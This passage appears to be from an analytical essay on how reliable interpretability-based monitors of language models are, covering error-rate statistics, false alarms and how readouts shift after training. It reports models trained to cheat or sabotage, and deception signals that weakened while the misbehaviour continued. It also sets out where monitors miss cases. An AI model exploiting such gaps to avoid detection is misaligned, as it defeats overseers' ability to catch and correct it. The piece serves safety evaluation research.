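Global methods can support a weaker guarantee. We could treat everything outside the readout as one input and estimate its total Sobol index, the share of variation in the output that involves it. If that share were 3%, the readout would account for most of the variation on typical inputs. But a rare case of sabotage, like the rare trigger described earlier, would barely change the index.

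### What it takes to know an error rate

A developer could do without coverage if the monitor were known to miss very few bad cases. Establishing this takes more labelled examples than one might expect, and neither derivatives nor global sensitivity methods can replace them.

Suppose a monitor catches all of 300 independent bad cases. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

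The cases also have to be independent. Anthropic's test of the blackmail scenario used 180 runs, but they came from six versions of one story. If a monitor caught every instance in six scenarios, and each scenario counted as one observation, the result would still be compatible with a miss rate of 39%. Finding the hidden flaw in both of two flawed models would be compatible with missing 78% of such models, even if the two were a random sample.

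False alarms become a problem when bad cases are rare. Take a monitor that detects 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and suppose that one transcript in 1,000 is bad. These are the expected results for a million transcripts:

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bad transcripts | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 good transcripts | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are correct, or about 8%. This may be acceptable if checking an alarm takes little effort, but it would not be if every alarm shut down a customer's agent. A developer can't predict this percentage from an AUROC alone, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common the bad cases are.

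#### Where labelled cases come from

If one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, a developer would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen transcripts to collect 300 bad ones, and someone would have to label them correctly. Correct labelling is possible when the misbehaviour is visible in the text, but a white-box monitor is supposed to catch cases where the text looks fine. If those cases are labelled with another readout, as Gurnee and colleagues did for test awareness, the evaluation measures how often two imperfect tools agree.

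Researchers therefore train models to misbehave. In a January 2026 test described on its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic checked whether its pre-release audits could catch models it had trained to sabotage it overtly. Such models have reliable labels because the researchers know which flaws they trained in. This makes the models useful for showing that a monitor doesn't work. If a monitor misses a deliberately trained flaw, there is little reason to trust it to catch a subtler one.

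Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because it is doubtful that these models represent their flaws the way a naturally misaligned model would. Narrow training could make a flaw unusually easy to read. But a flaw that developed over a long training run might be tied to more of the model's ordinary concepts and so be easier to read. We don't know the direction of this bias, so we can't correct for it.

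Even within a single model, the miss rate depends on which activations the monitor reads. In the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared most often in the readout when Gurnee and colleagues forced the response to begin with "I" and read the activation at that word. The signal was weaker on the first 20 tokens the model wrote by itself, which a monitor would read in ordinary use. There was no signal on prompts unrelated to programming.

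### When the model or its inputs change

An error rate is measured on one model and one population of inputs, and both change. Developers update their models often, and a readout that worked on one version may mean something different on the next.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can greatly change what a lens shows. In Anthropic's paper, a base model and its post-trained version both read a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and whose pain had gone. While the models were still reading, the post-trained model's lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". At the same word, the base model's lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels". A monitor that looked for signs of danger in the lens would have worked on the post-trained model and failed on the base model, though both went on to write similar answers.

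Post-training also affected words that a monitor might use as evidence of a hidden motive. "Fictional" often ranked highly when the post-trained model was playing a character, but never did in the base model on the same transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues' score for test awareness relies partly on that word. If users asked for more role-play, a monitor built on the score could raise more false alarms even though the model hadn't changed. In the example above, raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% would cut the share of alarms that are correct from 8% to 4%.

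Safety training can also change the signal. In the model that cheated at programming, a later round of safety training reduced the number of deception-related words in the lens. The model then behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved as a programming agent. An alarm threshold chosen before this training would have caught less misbehavior afterwards, and nobody would have known without retesting it.

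When a monitor's inputs change, its miss rate can rise by at most d, the total variation distance between the old and new populations of bad cases. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. If d is 0.05, a monitor with a miss rate of at most 1% on the old cases will miss at most 6% of the new ones. Estimating d is infeasible in practice for long transcripts, and there is no data to estimate it from for kinds of misbehaviour that have not yet occurred.

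A certificate for changes to the weights is possible in principle, by the same reasoning as for activations, but a training run moves the weights much further than the tiny distances that current proofs cover. The developer therefore has to rely on repeated testing, which means rebuilding the lens after each update, rerunning the labelled cases and comparing the alarm rate on ordinary traffic with its previous level. These tests show the new error rates only for the cases in the test set.

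### How far to rely on a monitor without these guarantees

Many researchers think imperfect readouts are worth using now. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* calls the Jacobian lens "useful (but limited)" as a source of hypotheses. Gurnee and colleagues also see it as one tool among several. An investigator can check a hypothesis by other means, so a wrong one mostly wastes time.

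The arithmetic supports this view if the methods make independent mistakes. Suppose we add a second monitor with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate. If we act only when both raise an alarm, we catch 81% of the bad cases, and 89% of our alarms are correct, up from 8% with one monitor. If we act when either raises one, we miss 1% of the bad cases instead of 10%, but get about twice as many false alarms.

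Independence is a strong assumption, though. Two monitors that use the same lens will tend to miss the same cases. A lens and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning have less in common, but both could miss a behaviour so automatic that the model neither writes about it nor represents it in words. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one missed, letting either one raise the alarm lowers the miss rate from 10% to 5%.

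Other researchers worry more about what people will conclude when a readout shows nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* reports that Tom McGrath, chief scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire, called the lens "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp". The design company ZURB paraphrases him as adding that something can be there without showing up, and that auditing calls for more of a guarantee. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and lists false confidence among the risks of this kind of research.

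The value of knowing that a monitor raised no alarm depends almost entirely on its detection rate for the behaviour in question. With 90% detection, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability that a transcript is bad from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900. With 10% detection, the probability falls only to about one in 1,100, which is too small a change to be much use. A developer can measure the detection rate for familiar kinds of misbehaviour. Auditors worry most about unfamiliar kinds, for which there are no labelled cases, so only coverage could justify assuming 90% detection.

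I think both positions are right, but about different decisions. Holding back a readout until it has coverage would be a mistake, because reading the chain of thought and testing behaviour don't have coverage either, and a developer who applied that standard consistently would have no monitors. If a developer would release a model based on its other tests and uses the lens only to look for reasons to delay, the lens can help even if it misses most problems, as long as nobody relaxes the other tests because of it. But if the developer would otherwise have delayed the release and goes ahead because the lens showed nothing, the decision depends on a miss rate that nobody has measured.
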